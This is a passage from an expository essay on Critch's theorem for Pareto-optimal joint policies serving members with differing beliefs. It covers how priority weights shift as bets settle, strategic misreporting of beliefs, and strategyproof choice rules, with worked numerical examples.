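the same sum as before. A policy is therefore efficient exactly when, for some pair of weights, it is the best policy for a single agent who faces the imaginary problem. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, give a cleaner version of this step, without a stray factor that appears in Critch's definition of the observation probabilities.

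No such coin exists, and neither Alice nor Bob believes in one. It is useful because standard results about single agents now apply to the joint policy. By Richard Bellman's principle of optimality, one can find the best policy by working backwards from the last step. After each history, the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, given what it will do later, and ignores histories that didn't happen. By Bayes' rule, the agent's probability that it is in member j's world is proportional to

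wⱼ · Pⱼ(observations so far | actions so far).

The machine avoids the impossibility theorems because its utility is state-dependent. B is part of the state, and the value of an outcome depends on B. Dai concluded that rationality needs a broader definition. For disagreements about facts, a smaller change seems to be enough, because the merged machine is an ordinary expected-utility maximizer once its description includes B.

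### The recursion

Together, these steps give Critch's theorem. A policy is Pareto efficient if and only if there are weights w₁ and w₂ such that, after every history h, it chooses an action a that maximizes

w₁·P₁(o₁…oᵢ | a₁…aᵢ₋₁)·E₁[U₁ | h, a] + w₂·P₂(o₁…oᵢ | a₁…aᵢ₋₁)·E₂[U₂ | h, a].

If several actions tie, it can randomize among them. Each member's term has three parts:

- wⱼ is the weight the members agreed on at the start.
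- Pⱼ(o₁…oᵢ | a₁…aᵢ₋₁) is the probability that member j's original beliefs gave to the observations so far, supposing that the machine took the actions it did. The actions themselves don't count for or against anyone's beliefs, because the machine chose them by a policy that both members know.
- Eⱼ[Uⱼ | h, a] is the utility that member j would expect after this history if the machine took action a now and followed the policy from then on. It uses member j's own beliefs, updated on the history.

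The product of the first two parts is the member's current *priority weight*. The same product of weight and probability determined Alice's and Bob's shares of the grain under logarithmic utility. With more than two members, the sum has one term for each member.

Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red. Alice gave this a probability of 0.9 and Bob gave it 0.1. Leaving out the common factor of one half, giving Alice the whole cake is worth 0.9 × 30 = 27, halving it is worth 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20, and giving it all to Bob is worth 0.1 × 30 = 3. If the cake looks green, the values of giving it all to Alice and giving it all to Bob are swapped. w₁ and w₂ never change, but the priority weights must shift after each observation for the machine to keep maximizing the sum agreed at the start.

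Nothing is uncertain once the robot has seen the cake, so the cake example doesn't show why the third part uses each member's own beliefs. Suppose instead that Ada and Ben let a machine choose between vines and barley after it observes the spring weather. Ada gives a dry spring a probability of 0.8 and Ben gives it 0.2. Both think the spring and summer weather are independent, so Ada still puts a dry summer at 0.7 and Ben still puts it at 0.4. Vines are then worth 7 to Ada and 2.4 to Ben, and barley is worth 6 to Ada and 5 to Ben. Ada and Ben start with equal weights.

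| | Priority weights (Ada, Ben) | Vines | Barley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the spring | 0.5, 0.5 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| After a dry spring | 0.8, 0.2 | 6.08 | 5.8 |
| After a wet spring | 0.2, 0.8 | 3.32 | 5.2 |

The machine plants vines after a dry spring and barley after a wet one, although both owners consider the spring irrelevant to the harvest. Ada expects 6.8 from this policy and Ben expects 4.48. Under a lottery with a 20 per cent chance of vines, Ben would still expect 4.48, but Ada would expect only 6.2. The spring weather works better than a lottery because each owner thinks its odds are in their favour.

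The table values vines for Ada by her forecast and for Ben by his, because each will use their own forecast to judge the policy before agreeing to it. In the imaginary problem, Ada's utility counts only if the environment works as she believes, so the calculation doesn't include the value of vines to her under Ben's forecast. A machine that applied one pooled forecast to both owners would miss some of their agreements, just as the representative agent was indifferent between the agreement about the grain and its reverse.

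If the members have the same beliefs, they give every series of observations the same probability. That factor then drops out, and the machine maximizes

E[w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ | h, a],

which is Harsanyi's rule with fixed weights. Harsanyi's theorem is the usual technical argument for building AI systems that aggregate people's preferences, according to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which cites Critch and Russell for the point that it requires common beliefs.

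### A simulated agent on a frozen lake

Desai and colleagues tested a simple agent of this kind in a modified version of FrozenLake, a standard test environment in which an agent moves around a grid towards a goal. They added a second goal and gave the agent two members to serve. The first member wants it to reach goal 1 and is certain that every move succeeds. The second wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that each move has a 0.2 probability of slipping, which takes the agent to the wrong neighbouring square. The researchers computed the policy in advance with an approximate planning method, then ran it in a world that matched one member's beliefs.

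In the world without slipping, the agent first headed for goal 2, but after eight successful moves it turned and went to goal 1. The first member had given each success a probability of 1 and the second had given it 0.8, so each success multiplied the first member's relative weight by 1.25, or by about six over the eight moves. In the slippery world, the agent's first move failed. The first member had considered this impossible, so its weight fell to zero at once, and the agent went to goal 2.

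The researchers also simulated what the losing member would expect at each point, using that member's own beliefs and 100 runs from each position. In the world without slipping, the second member expected a good chance of success until the agent turned, when this expectation fell sharply. In the slippery world, the first member could see after one move that the agent would never go to goal 1.

These runs show that a steady shift in the weights can change behaviour abruptly, and that a member who is certain of something can lose all influence after one surprise. They add little support to the theorem, which the authors had already proved.

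In the reviews published by NIPS (2018), the conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer wanted stronger experiments because the theory is about partial observation, but the agent in the test could always see which square it was on. A second found the idea "conceptually genius" but thought people would often choose a fair policy over an efficient one that favours somebody else, and doubted that members would be willing or able to state their beliefs precisely enough. The third pointed out that the method isn't really reinforcement learning, because the agent calculates its policy from models it already has and doesn't learn from rewards.

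The objection to the name seems right, but it doesn't affect the theorem. The need for precise beliefs is a bigger problem, because the machine multiplies the stated probabilities at every step. If a member's stated probability for each observation is 5 per cent too low, after 50 observations that member will have about a thirteenth of the relative weight their real beliefs would have given them. The third reviewer mentioned planning methods that accept imprecise probabilities, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

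### Settling bets or discovering values

Critch offers two ways to understand the shifting weights. The first is that the machine settles bets between the members. If Alice is 90 per cent sure that the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse will appear tomorrow and Bob is 80 per cent sure that they won't, both will want a policy that favours Alice if the Horsemen appear and Bob if they don't. Under the recursion, their appearance multiplies Alice's weight relative to Bob's by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and their absence divides it by 0.8/0.1 = 8. An efficient policy settles such a bet at every step, leaving no further bet that both members want and the machine could settle.

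Critch and Russell compare the machine to someone who arbitrates a $100 bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The year may not affect any other decision the bettors make, but the arbiter needs to know it to decide whom to pay. Critch and Russell expect contracts between parties with different beliefs to contain similar bets, often unintentionally. Stating the bets openly might make a contract more attractive to both sides, provided that the loser still honours it.

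On the second reading, the hidden coin leaves the agent in the imaginary problem unsure both how the world works and which utility function is right to pursue, and the two answers are linked. When its observations favour Alice's picture of the world, it also becomes more confident that her values are correct. Many people feel that observing the world can answer moral questions, though philosophers often regard this as confusing what is with what ought to be. Critch suggests that if a person acts roughly like an efficient compromise between several outlooks, each with its own beliefs and values, then a shift towards one outlook's values might feel to them like finding the answer to a moral question.

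For example, someone might be divided between a cautious outlook that expects strangers to cheat and a generous one that expects them to be honest. After years of dealing with honest strangers, this person would become more generous, even where the honesty of strangers makes no difference. This is an interesting guess about moral experience, but Critch gives no evidence that people work this way. The guess also gives no reason to trust such moral discoveries, because the facts are linked to the values only through the beliefs that happened to occur with those values in the same outlook.

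### Members with different time preferences

Critch told Filan that by the end of 2020 individual researchers had shown interest in the theorem but no group had taken it up. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives a result with a similar structure for objectives that discount the future at different rates, with everyone using the same probabilities.

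In Pitis's example, an agent has two objectives, work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 today, and its value halves with each day of delay. A day of work is worth 0.3 today and loses only a tenth of its value with each day of delay. Adding the two objectives, the agent values working forever at 3.0 and playing forever at 1.0. Its best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow, which is worth 3.2. But if it repeats the calculation every morning with the original weights, it will play every day, which is the worst of the three plans.

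To carry out its plan, the agent has to remember that play has lost half its weight since the start and work has lost only a tenth. Pitis proves that no rule whose rewards depend only on the current state and action can combine all such objectives consistently, and solves the problem by having the agent track one extra number for each objective. So here too the weights must shift if the agent is to keep to its original plan, but they follow a fixed schedule and don't depend on what the agent observes. Critch's theorem already allows members to discount at different rates, because each member's utility applies to the whole sequence of states as judged at the start.

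Pitis also warns that if the machine has better information than its members, serving each of them by their own beliefs can be worse for them as a group, and so recommends trying to bring their probabilities together first. In the cake example, the loss doesn't depend on what the machine knows, because the bet gives the members a total utility of 30 whatever the colour, while halving the cake gives them 40. Like the bet about the grain, the cake bet fails the test of no-betting Pareto dominance.

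## What happens to the weights over time, and whether members should accept it

A joint policy that starts by giving two members equal weight can eventually ignore one of them. How soon this happens depends on how much better the other member predicts.

### How fast the weights move

At each observation, the recursion multiplies a member's priority weight by the probability that the member gave to that observation, given everything the machine had seen before. Only the ratio of the weights affects the machine's choices. Let R be member 1's weight divided by member 2's. When the machine observes o,

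log R (after) = log R (before) + log [P₁(o)/P₂(o)].

Suppose the machine observes a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Alice gives heads a probability of 0.6, Bob gives it 0.4, and they start with equal weights. Each head multiplies R, the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's, by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each tail divides it by 1.5. The natural logarithm of R therefore rises by 0.405 after a head and falls by the same amount after a tail. Its average change, or *drift*, is 0.6 × 0.405 − 0.4 × 0.405 = 0.081 per toss.

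Fifty tosses typically give 30 heads and 20 tails. Alice's relative weight is then 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so she holds about 98 per cent of the total. She typically holds 69 per cent after 10 tosses and 84 per cent after 20. Bob still has about a 6 per cent chance of being ahead after 50 tosses.

The general formula for the drift uses the *Kullback-Leibler distance*, which measures how far a forecast is from the truth. If the true probabilities are q and the member's are p, the distance is

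D(q, p) = q(s₁)·log[q(s₁)/p(s₁)] + … + q(sₖ)·log[q(sₖ)/p(sₖ)].

The distance D(q, P) is zero if the forecast P is correct and positive otherwise. If the observations are independent draws from q, the drift of log R is D(q, P₂) − D(q, P₁). Alice's distance is 0 and Bob's is 0.081.

This distance can rank forecasts differently from the gap between two percentages. If the coin landed heads 90 per cent of the time, a member who said 99 per cent would have a distance of 0.144, and one who said 80 per cent would have 0.037. The first member would lose weight to the second, because each tail is much more surprising to someone who gave it a 1 per cent chance.

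Economists knew these dynamics from financial markets. In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley (2006) derive the same equation for the wealth of investors with logarithmic utility who keep betting against one another. They point out that wealth moves between the investors exactly as probability moves between hypotheses under Bayes' rule.

### When nobody is right

If every member is wrong, the one whose forecast is closest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler distance still ends up with almost all the weight. With the 60 per cent coin, a member who says 50 per cent eventually takes almost all the weight from one who says 40.

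If two members are equally wrong, as Alice and Bob are when the coin is fair, the drift is zero and log R wanders at random. Blume and Easley prove that two such investors each repeatedly come close to owning everything and to owning nothing. After 50 tosses of a fair coin, there is a 48 per cent chance that either Alice or Bob holds more than 90 per cent of the weight, though neither has predicted better than the other on any principled measure. An equally weighted average of their forecasts would be exactly right, but the weights don't stay equal for long.

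The weights also depend on patience. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, show that in any Pareto-optimal allocation, only beliefs and discount factors determine whose consumption eventually vanishes. Suppose Alice values each period at 90 per cent of the one before and Bob values it at 98 per cent. Bob's patience raises the log of his weight relative to Alice's by log(0.98/0.90) = 0.085 per toss, slightly more than the 0.081 he loses by predicting badly, so Alice's consumption eventually vanishes.

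A member who is open to learning is much better protected against losing weight than one with a fixed forecast. Suppose Bob starts out thinking the coin is equally likely to land heads 40 per cent of the time or 60 per cent of the time. His probability for any series of tosses is then at least half of Alice's, so her weight can never exceed twice his, and he always keeps at least a third of the total. If he instead starts out considering every possible bias equally likely, he learns more slowly, and typically holds about 15 per cent of the weight after 50 tosses and less than 2 per cent after 5,000.

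*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) studies this kind of competition between learners by measuring each investor's *regret*, which is how far the logarithm of their wealth falls short of what the best fixed strategy in hindsight would have given them. An investor survives only if their regret never exceeds a rival's by more than some constant. Computer scientists usually count a method as a success if its regret grows only with the logarithm of time, but an investor using such a method can still lose everything to a Bayesian who started with a finite list of hypotheses that included the truth.

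But the Bayesian loses to a rival who assumes less about the world if the truth lies even slightly outside the list, or if the Bayesian makes tiny random errors in updating. Easley and colleagues suggest modifying the updating so that no hypothesis ever becomes negligible. Members of a joint policy could protect themselves similarly by including such doubts in the beliefs they bring to the agreement.

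### Why each member expects to gain

If the first toss is heads, Alice's share of the weight rises from 50 to 60 per cent, and if it is tails, it falls to 40. By her own forecast, she expects a share of 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52 per cent. Bob also expects 52 per cent for himself. In general, members never expect their own share to fall, and they expect it to rise whenever they disagree about the next observation, because they gain weight after observations they thought more likely than the others did. Only someone who used the weighted average of Alice's and Bob's forecasts would expect no change.

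Suppose Alice and Bob's robot sees a coin toss every day and then serves a cake. As before, they each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. The robot gives the whole cake to anyone with more than two thirds of the weight, and a lead of two tosses is enough to reach that.

| Expected utility on day 50 | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| By the member's own forecast | 27.9 | 27.9 |
| By the true probability of heads | 27.9 | 2.5 |
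| If the robot always halves the cake | 20 | 20 |

Both prefer the policy to equal halves, although it will probably leave Bob with almost nothing.

Bob may not notice his mistake as he loses. Blume and colleagues simulate two people who trade for 100 periods. One correctly believes that a state has a probability of 0.5, and the other is certain that the probability is 0.55. On average, the second person's consumption falls from 49 to 43 per cent of the total, and they lose as much welfare as if they had permanently given up 6.45 per cent of their consumption. Halfway through, the second person still expects to prosper and regards the losses as bad luck. The decline is slow because the error is small. At this drift of about 0.005 per period, the better predictor would need about 800 observations to reach 98 per cent of the weight.

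### Whether the agreement deserves respect

Alice and Bob's agreement is spuriously unanimous in Mongin's sense, since it rests on opposed forecasts and opposed wishes.

Blume and colleagues make the same objection with a larger group. Suppose a proposal will benefit one of N equal groups and harm all the others, and each group is sure that it will be the one that benefits. Everyone supports the proposal, even though everyone knows it will harm nearly everyone. Blume and colleagues also prove that when two people assign different probabilities to some history, and both receive something, a division that is efficient by their own beliefs cannot be efficient under any single true distribution. Whichever distribution is true, some other division would make both people better off on average.

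A defender can reply that Mongin's argument is about a planner who needs reasons for ranking options, whereas Alice and Bob are bargaining for themselves. If they reject every policy that settles bets, they may not cooperate at all. Suppose each could get 22 a day from a robot of their own. They would both turn down a shared robot that always halves the cake, but they would accept the one that follows the coin, because each expects to get about 25 a day from it on average over the first 50 days.

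This is close to Critch's reason for studying efficient policies. In the interview with Filan on the AI research podcast AXRP, Critch said that the theorem describes what people will get if they want an agreement as attractive as possible to everyone beforehand, and that it is not a recommendation. Critch thinks many of the outcomes are bad, and sees a trade-off between cooperation and fairness because the policy rewards whoever had more accurate beliefs when they signed.

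Critch's example was the podcast itself. A guest agrees to an interview believing that the recording software protects privacy, while the host knows that it doesn't. When the guest finds out, they have in effect lost a bet, one they might never have agreed to without the false belief. A joint policy can settle bets like this at every step, so that the loser's weight "goes down and down and down". Critch mainly feared that someone would simply run the formula, and people would discover too late what they had agreed to.

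Filan answered that we already tolerate institutions that reward people for knowing more, such as the stock market. Critch doubted that people are content with this, citing the Occupy Wall Street protests, and said that the market concentrates resources among those who can afford to predict well. Filan pointed out that someone who knows little can still buy a fund that holds the whole market. Members under a joint policy have no obvious equivalent to that fund, because the machine turns every disagreement about its observations into a bet, whether or not they want to gamble.

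The defence seems sound for two owners who know each other's forecasts, understand that one of them will lose, and can bear the loss. It is weaker for two governments sharing a powerful AI system. Nehring distinguishes self-interest from responsibility for others, and the governments' negotiators would be betting with the interests of citizens, including future ones, who never agreed to the terms.

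Members could also limit the bets. Blume and colleagues compare two restrictions on markets: a borrowing limit, which caps how much a trader can lose, and a transaction tax, which only slows the losses. A minimum priority weight would work like the borrowing limit. If neither Alice's nor Bob's share could fall below 34 per cent, the robot would halve every cake. But on day 50 each would expect 7.9 less by their own forecast, so a floor this high would remove the bet's appeal as well as its danger.

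### Keeping the loser in the agreement

After any history that both members considered possible, the rest of an efficient policy still maximizes the weighted sum of their expected utilities, using their current priority weights and updated beliefs. Renegotiating at that point therefore can't make both better off. If another continuation were better for both, including it in the original plan would have raised the original weighted sum.

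One member may still have good reason to break the agreement. Suppose the first 50 tosses give 30 heads, so Alice leads by ten with 50 days left. Bob still thinks tails is likelier and expects her lead to shrink by one toss every five days. Even so, he doesn't expect more than about 16 from the robot on any remaining day. He would rather halve every cake, but Alice expects nearly all of them and will refuse. If the partnership had years to run, Bob might stay willingly because he would expect to overtake her. If he had come to accept that the coin favours heads, he would not expect to overtake her and would be more likely to leave.

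Desai and colleagues recognized that losing parties might be tempted to end cooperation, so they measured what each member expected as their simulated agent moved across the frozen lake. If Alice foresees that Bob will leave when he falls behind, his side of the bet is worth little to her, and she may not sign. The members therefore need a way to commit, such as a deposit or an enforceable contract. A machine that neither of them could stop would also work. But Critch and Russell observe that owners usually still live in the machine's environment, and they leave the case where owners keep some control over it to future work.

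Without such means, members can only make bets that the loser would still honour. The policy must therefore never let any member's prospects fall below what they could get by leaving, and the recursion does not guarantee this.

### What the theorem leaves to the negotiators

Efficiency alone is a weak requirement. Critch notes that a policy of serving Alice and ignoring Bob is efficient, although Bob would never agree to it. Each side will reject a policy that leaves it worse off than having no agreement, which rules out such extremes but usually leaves a range of starting weights to bargain over. Critch suggests using the bargaining theory of John Nash and Roger Myerson, which would need to be extended to long sequences of decisions.

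Starting weights may matter less than they seem to in a long partnership with many observations. If Bob began with 90 per cent of the weight, Alice's weight would typically match his after about 27 tosses. The forecasts are therefore a larger issue for negotiators in such a partnership than the starting weights, though the starting weights could decide almost everything if the partnership is short.

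Information is harder to bargain over. Suppose Alice has a record of old tosses that would convince Bob. If she shows it to him before they sign, they will no longer disagree, and with equal weights she will get half of each cake. She gains more by keeping it to herself. Critch suggests that members could arrange to trade influence for information by each stating what they would believe given any belief the other might hold. They could then look for a pair of beliefs in which each is that member's stated response to the other. There may be several such pairs, with no clear way to choose between them.

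Critch sets this problem aside by assuming common knowledge, and adds that a weaker condition is enough, namely a persistent disagreement that the machine cannot resolve. Even that may be hard to recognize. In the interview, Critch imagined two people who argue about privacy from AI systems until they reach a testable disagreement. One predicts that people without privacy will be distressed, and the other that they won't. They go home satisfied, but one of them counts slight nervousness as distress and the other does not, so a machine that settled their bet would be rewarding one person's use of the word.

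Critch also told Filan that the framework deals badly with people who change their minds by thinking, without observing anything new. The policy keeps using the beliefs they had when they signed, together with the updates those beliefs implied. A member who later finds a flaw in their reasoning can't withdraw the bets based on that reasoning.

### Coalitions and the parts of one mind

The theorem also applies to a coalition whose members choose a joint policy themselves, without a separate machine. The forum post *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!* uses it this way. The post assumes that the members somehow reach an efficient policy, and it treats each member's priority weight as their influence in the coalition.

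It then compares the changes in influence with the *Kelly rule*, the betting rule that makes a gambler's money grow fastest in the long run. Following it is equivalent to dividing all one's money among the possible results in proportion to the probabilities one assigns them. Suppose Alice and Bob each have 50 coins, and Alice puts 30 on heads and 20 on tails, while Bob does the reverse. If the coin lands heads, they divide the pot of 100 in proportion to their stakes on heads, so Alice gets 60 coins and Bob gets 40. Their priority weights change in the same way.

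The post adds that this is an odd way for a selfish member to bet. The Kelly rule suits someone who values each doubling of their money equally, but members rarely value influence that way. If Alice leads by ten tosses, the next toss has no effect on that day's cake, but if she leads by one, it decides whether she gets a whole cake or half. A selfish bettor would care only about the toss in the second case, yet the weights change by the same factor in both. The post concludes that the members are betting for the common good, since these changes keep the coalition's policy efficient.

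Not every small bet has to appeal to both sides. The post calls those that don't "altruistic", which may be too strong, because a selfish member can accept the whole policy if it beats their alternatives. One reader suggested in the comments that a member's probabilities could instead express how much they care about each possible future. On this view, the bets trade influence in one future for influence in another, and nobody has to be mistaken.

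The members of a coalition can also be *subagents*, the competing parts of a single mind. A subagent can't take its share and leave, so it has no outside option in the ordinary sense, but no court can hold it to an agreement. The case for settling bets seems weaker for subagents. Suppose one part of a person cares about health and keeps predicting illnesses that never come, while another cares about pleasure and predicts well. Under an efficient policy, the person would gradually stop looking after their health, even though the failed predictions aren't evidence of how much health matters. Two owners might accept a similar result in order to cooperate, because otherwise each would build their own machine. A single person can instead pool both parts' forecasts and keep the weights on their values fixed.

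## Misreporting beliefs to sway the group's decision

Pooling rules and joint policies both use the members' probabilities, and members may not report these honestly. Suppose a town will build a flood barrier if the average of Ann's and Bob's reported flood risks is at least 0.5. Ann puts the risk at 0.6 and wants the barrier. Bob puts it at 0.3 and doesn't. If both are honest, the average is 0.45 and the town does not build. Ann can raise the average to 0.5 by reporting 0.7. If Bob expects this, he can lower it to 0.35 by reporting 0. Ann can then report 1 and bring it back to 0.5. Neither can report a more extreme number, so the town builds the barrier.

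As long as Ann wanted the barrier and Bob didn't, they would have reported 1 and 0 whatever their real forecasts were. The decision therefore depended only on the town's threshold, and with a threshold of 0.51 Bob would have won. The town would have learned as much by asking each of them whether they wanted a barrier.

### Exaggeration among people with the same values

Members may exaggerate their beliefs even when they all want the same thing. In *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules*, Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi (2024) study a group that invests its common wealth. The members all have the same logarithmic utility for the group's wealth and disagree only about probabilities. Each member wants to divide the money among the states in proportion to their own probabilities, as with Alice and Bob's claims on grain. The group averages the reported probabilities and invests accordingly.

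Suppose there are two states, and Ada gives a dry summer a probability of 0.7 while Ben gives it 0.4. Each wants the average to match their own forecast, so each exaggerates to offset the other. They reach a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither can gain by changing only their own report, when Ada reports 1 and Ben reports 0. The group then uses 0.5. If Ben's real forecast were 0.6, Ada would still report 1, but Ben could bring the average to exactly 0.6 by reporting 0.2.

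In both cases, the group ends up with the median of Ada's forecast, Ben's forecast and 0.5. With n members, the result is the median of their forecasts and the evenly spaced values 1/n, 2/n, …, (n − 1)/n. So a group may look sharply polarized to observers even though its members hold moderate views. Chambers and colleagues suggest that such exaggeration is common in disputes about the environment and health.

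With three states, exaggeration can leave everyone worse off. Suppose Alice gives the states probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and Bob gives them 0, 1/2 and 1/2. Honest reports average 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. In equilibrium, Alice reports 2/3, 1/3 and 0, Bob reports 0, 1/3 and 2/3, and the group gives each state 1/3. Both would have preferred the honest average. Each overstates the probability of the state that the other considers impossible, and understates the probability of the state they both consider possible, relying on the other to support it.

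A planner could use a different rule. Chambers and colleagues ask which rules a planner can *implement*, meaning that some procedure has equilibria that always give the result the rule would give for the members' true beliefs. Such a rule must give the same result if members move some or all of the way towards the group's probability. Averaging fails this test. If Ann came to accept the town's average of 0.45, the average would fall to 0.375. The geometric median, which is the forecast with the smallest total distance from the members' own, passes for an odd number of members, and a planner can implement it for groups of three or more. The test also allows a rule that uses the betting odds that would result if members with equal money bet against one another.

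These results assume that the members know one another's beliefs and only the planner doesn't. A stricter requirement is that no one can gain by lying, whatever the others report. A median rule meets this requirement when there are two states, but Chambers and colleagues leave open whether any rule does when there are more, apart from rules that copy one member or ignore everyone.

*The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2023) defines manipulation without referring to the members' preferences. A rule is manipulable if a member can ever move the group's probability for some proposition closer to their own by misreporting. Dietrich and List prove that every rule is manipulable if it adopts the members' probabilities whenever they all agree and does not always copy the same member. The only exceptions arise when the group considers just one proposition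 and its negation.

Their proof shows that a non-manipulable rule must set the group's probability for each proposition using only the members' probabilities for that proposition. An older theorem then implies that the rule must be a weighted average. But a member with some but not all of the weight can pull the average towards their own view by exaggerating, unless they are already reporting 0 or 1.

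### Hiding confidence from a joint policy

Under a joint policy, a member can gain by appearing less confident than they are. In the earlier example of a robot that bets on the colour of a cake for Alice and Bob, Alice gives red a probability of 90 per cent and Bob gives it 10 per cent. If both report honestly and start with equal weights, Alice gets the cake if it looks red, Bob gets it if it looks green, and each has an expected utility of 27.

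Suppose Bob is honest but Alice reports 50 per cent. With a whole cake worth 30 and half worth 20, the robot still gives Alice everything if her share of the priority weight is above 2/3, gives Bob everything if her share is below 1/3, and splits the cake equally if her share is between the two.

| Colour | Alice's share of the weight if honest | Result | Alice's share if she reports 50 per cent | Result |
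|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1) = 90% | All to Alice | 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) = 83% | All to Alice |
| Green | 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9) = 10% | All to Bob | 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9) = 36% | Halve it |

By her true beliefs, Alice now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29. Bob expects 0.9 × 20 = 18, which is less than the 20 he would get if the robot always halved the cake.

Alice's reported probabilities must add up to 100 per cent, so the more she reports for red, the less she can report for green. Bob gives red so little probability that she wins the red cake with any report for red above 20 per cent. She also keeps her half of the green cake as long as that report is below 55 per cent. Any report between these limits gives her 29.

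Bob can do the same. The table shows what each expects by their true beliefs, with Alice's figure first.

| | Bob is honest | Bob reports 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is honest | 27, 27 | 18, 29 |
| Alice reports 50 per cent | 29, 18 | 20, 20 |

Each person does better by reporting 50 per cent than by being honest, whatever the other does. If both report 50 per cent, the colour no longer changes either person's weight and the robot always halves the cake. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each pursues their own advantage and both lose the bet they wanted.

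Bob could work out before signing that Alice's report leaves him with only 18, and insist on a larger starting weight. He can't do this if they fix the weights first and report their beliefs afterwards. Critch left the problem of honest reporting open, and pointed out that members may also lie about other things. For example, Alice might negotiate a higher starting weight by exaggerating how well she could do without an agreement.

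### Rules under which nobody gains by lying

A rule is *strategyproof* if no member can gain by misreporting their beliefs or values, whatever the others report. Such a rule exists for the cake. Suppose Alice initially decides what happens if the cake is green, and Bob decides if it is red. They swap if Alice reports that red is likelier than green and Bob reports the opposite. If they report their actual beliefs, they swap and each expects 27, the same as under the efficient joint policy. Neither gains by lying, because a false report can only block a swap that the member wants or allow one that they don't.

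Bahel and Sprumont (2020), in *Strategyproof Choice of Social Acts*, found all the strategyproof rules that are also *unanimous*, meaning that they choose an act whenever it is everyone's favourite. The theorem assumes that there are at least three outcomes, that every act is available and that nobody is indifferent between two acts. In each state, the rule must then choose some member's favourite outcome. To decide whose, it divides the states into blocks and treats each block in one of three ways:

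- *Fixed control*: the rule assigns each state in the block to a member in advance.
- *A menu*: one member chooses the event they think likeliest from a fixed list and controls it, while a second member controls the rest of the block.
- *A swap*: two members each control part of the block, and exchange parts if both report that they would rather have the other's.

If the cake could also look blue, for instance, Alice might name the colour she thinks is most likely. She would control the cake if it turned out to be that colour, and Bob would control it otherwise. Different blocks can involve different pairs, so everyone in a large group can have some control.

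*Strategyproof Choice of Acts* (Bahel and Sprumont, 2017), an earlier version of the work, gives an example that shows why a menu must not involve a third person. Suppose Alice values her own favourite outcome at 1, Bob's at almost 1 and Carol's at 0. She gives red, green and blue probabilities of 0.52, 0.12 and 0.36. If she names red, Bob controls green and Carol controls blue, so she expects about 0.52 + 0.12 = 0.64. If she names blue, Bob controls red and Carol controls green, so she expects about 0.36 + 0.52 = 0.88. She therefore lies and names blue, to leave Carol with the least likely colour.

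These strategyproof rules lose a lot of efficiency because they never choose a compromise that is nobody's favourite. Suppose one member values three outcomes at 1, 0.99 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.99 and 1. The middle outcome is almost perfect for both, but no strategyproof and unanimous rule will choose it in any state. Similarly, the robot could never halve the cake. If Alice and Bob both thought red and green about equally likely, each would expect about 15 from controlling one colour but could get 20 by sharing. Unless one member controls every state, any such rule will sometimes choose an act when every member prefers another. Asking about beliefs can reduce the loss. If two members each control some of the states in advance, letting them swap can make both better off and never makes either worse off.

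These rules also treat members differently, since someone must decide in advance who controls what. Bahel (2024), in *Anonymous and Strategy-Proof Voting under Subjective Expected Utility Preferences*, notes that no strategyproof and unanimous rule treats all members alike. Equal treatment becomes possible if the rule must respect unanimity only among the outcomes it can choose in each state. The group then divides the states into blocks and, for each block, either fixes the outcome or votes between two preselected outcomes.

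Some of these votes can use members' beliefs. In Bahel's example, ten friends planning a reunion choose between a beach and an amusement park for each kind of weather, cloudy or sunny. If at least seven prefer the beach, they go there in either weather, and if at most three do, they go to the park in either weather. Otherwise they vote on whether to visit the beach if it is cloudy and the park if it is sunny, or the reverse. This is fairer than giving two friends control, but someone still has to choose the two options beforehand.

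Members also have to understand that they can't gain by lying. A stricter standard, *obvious* strategyproofness, requires the worst result that could follow an honest answer to be at least as good as the best that could follow a lie. Panda and Pramanik (2026) prove in *Obviously Strategy-proof Choice of Social Acts* that the only unanimous rules that meet this standard let one fixed member decide everything.

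The difficulty is that members don't know one another's favourites. If Alice answers honestly, Bob may choose something she hates in the states he controls, whereas if she lies, he may share her favourite. The worst result of honesty can therefore be worse than the best result of lying, even though honesty is better for her whatever Bob would choose. Asking Bob for his favourite first gives him the same problem. In the cake example, everyone already knows what Alice and Bob want, so both can easily see that they should honestly answer the question about swapping. The theorem is more discouraging for groups whose members know little about one another's values.

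### Paying for accuracy when the expert has a stake

Another approach is to pay people for accurate forecasts. A *scoring rule* sets a payment that depends on the forecast and on what happens. It is *proper* if people maximize their expected payment by reporting their true beliefs, and *strictly proper* if every other report pays less on average. The quadratic rule, for example, pays

S(p, s) = 2p(s) − [p(s₁)² + … + p(sₖ)²],

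where p is the reported forecast and s is the state that occurs. With two states, someone who believes q and reports p loses 2(p − q)² on average.

This is a weak deterrent if the forecaster cares about the decision. Ann loses only 0.02 by reporting a flood risk of 0.7 instead of 0.6, so she will lie if the barrier is worth more than that to her. The town could multiply the payments, but a smaller lie is enough to change the decision when her real forecast is close to the threshold. If it were 0.698, she would lose only 0.000008 under the original payments by reporting 0.7. To deter her when the barrier is worth 1 to her, the town would have to multiply the payments by more than 125,000.

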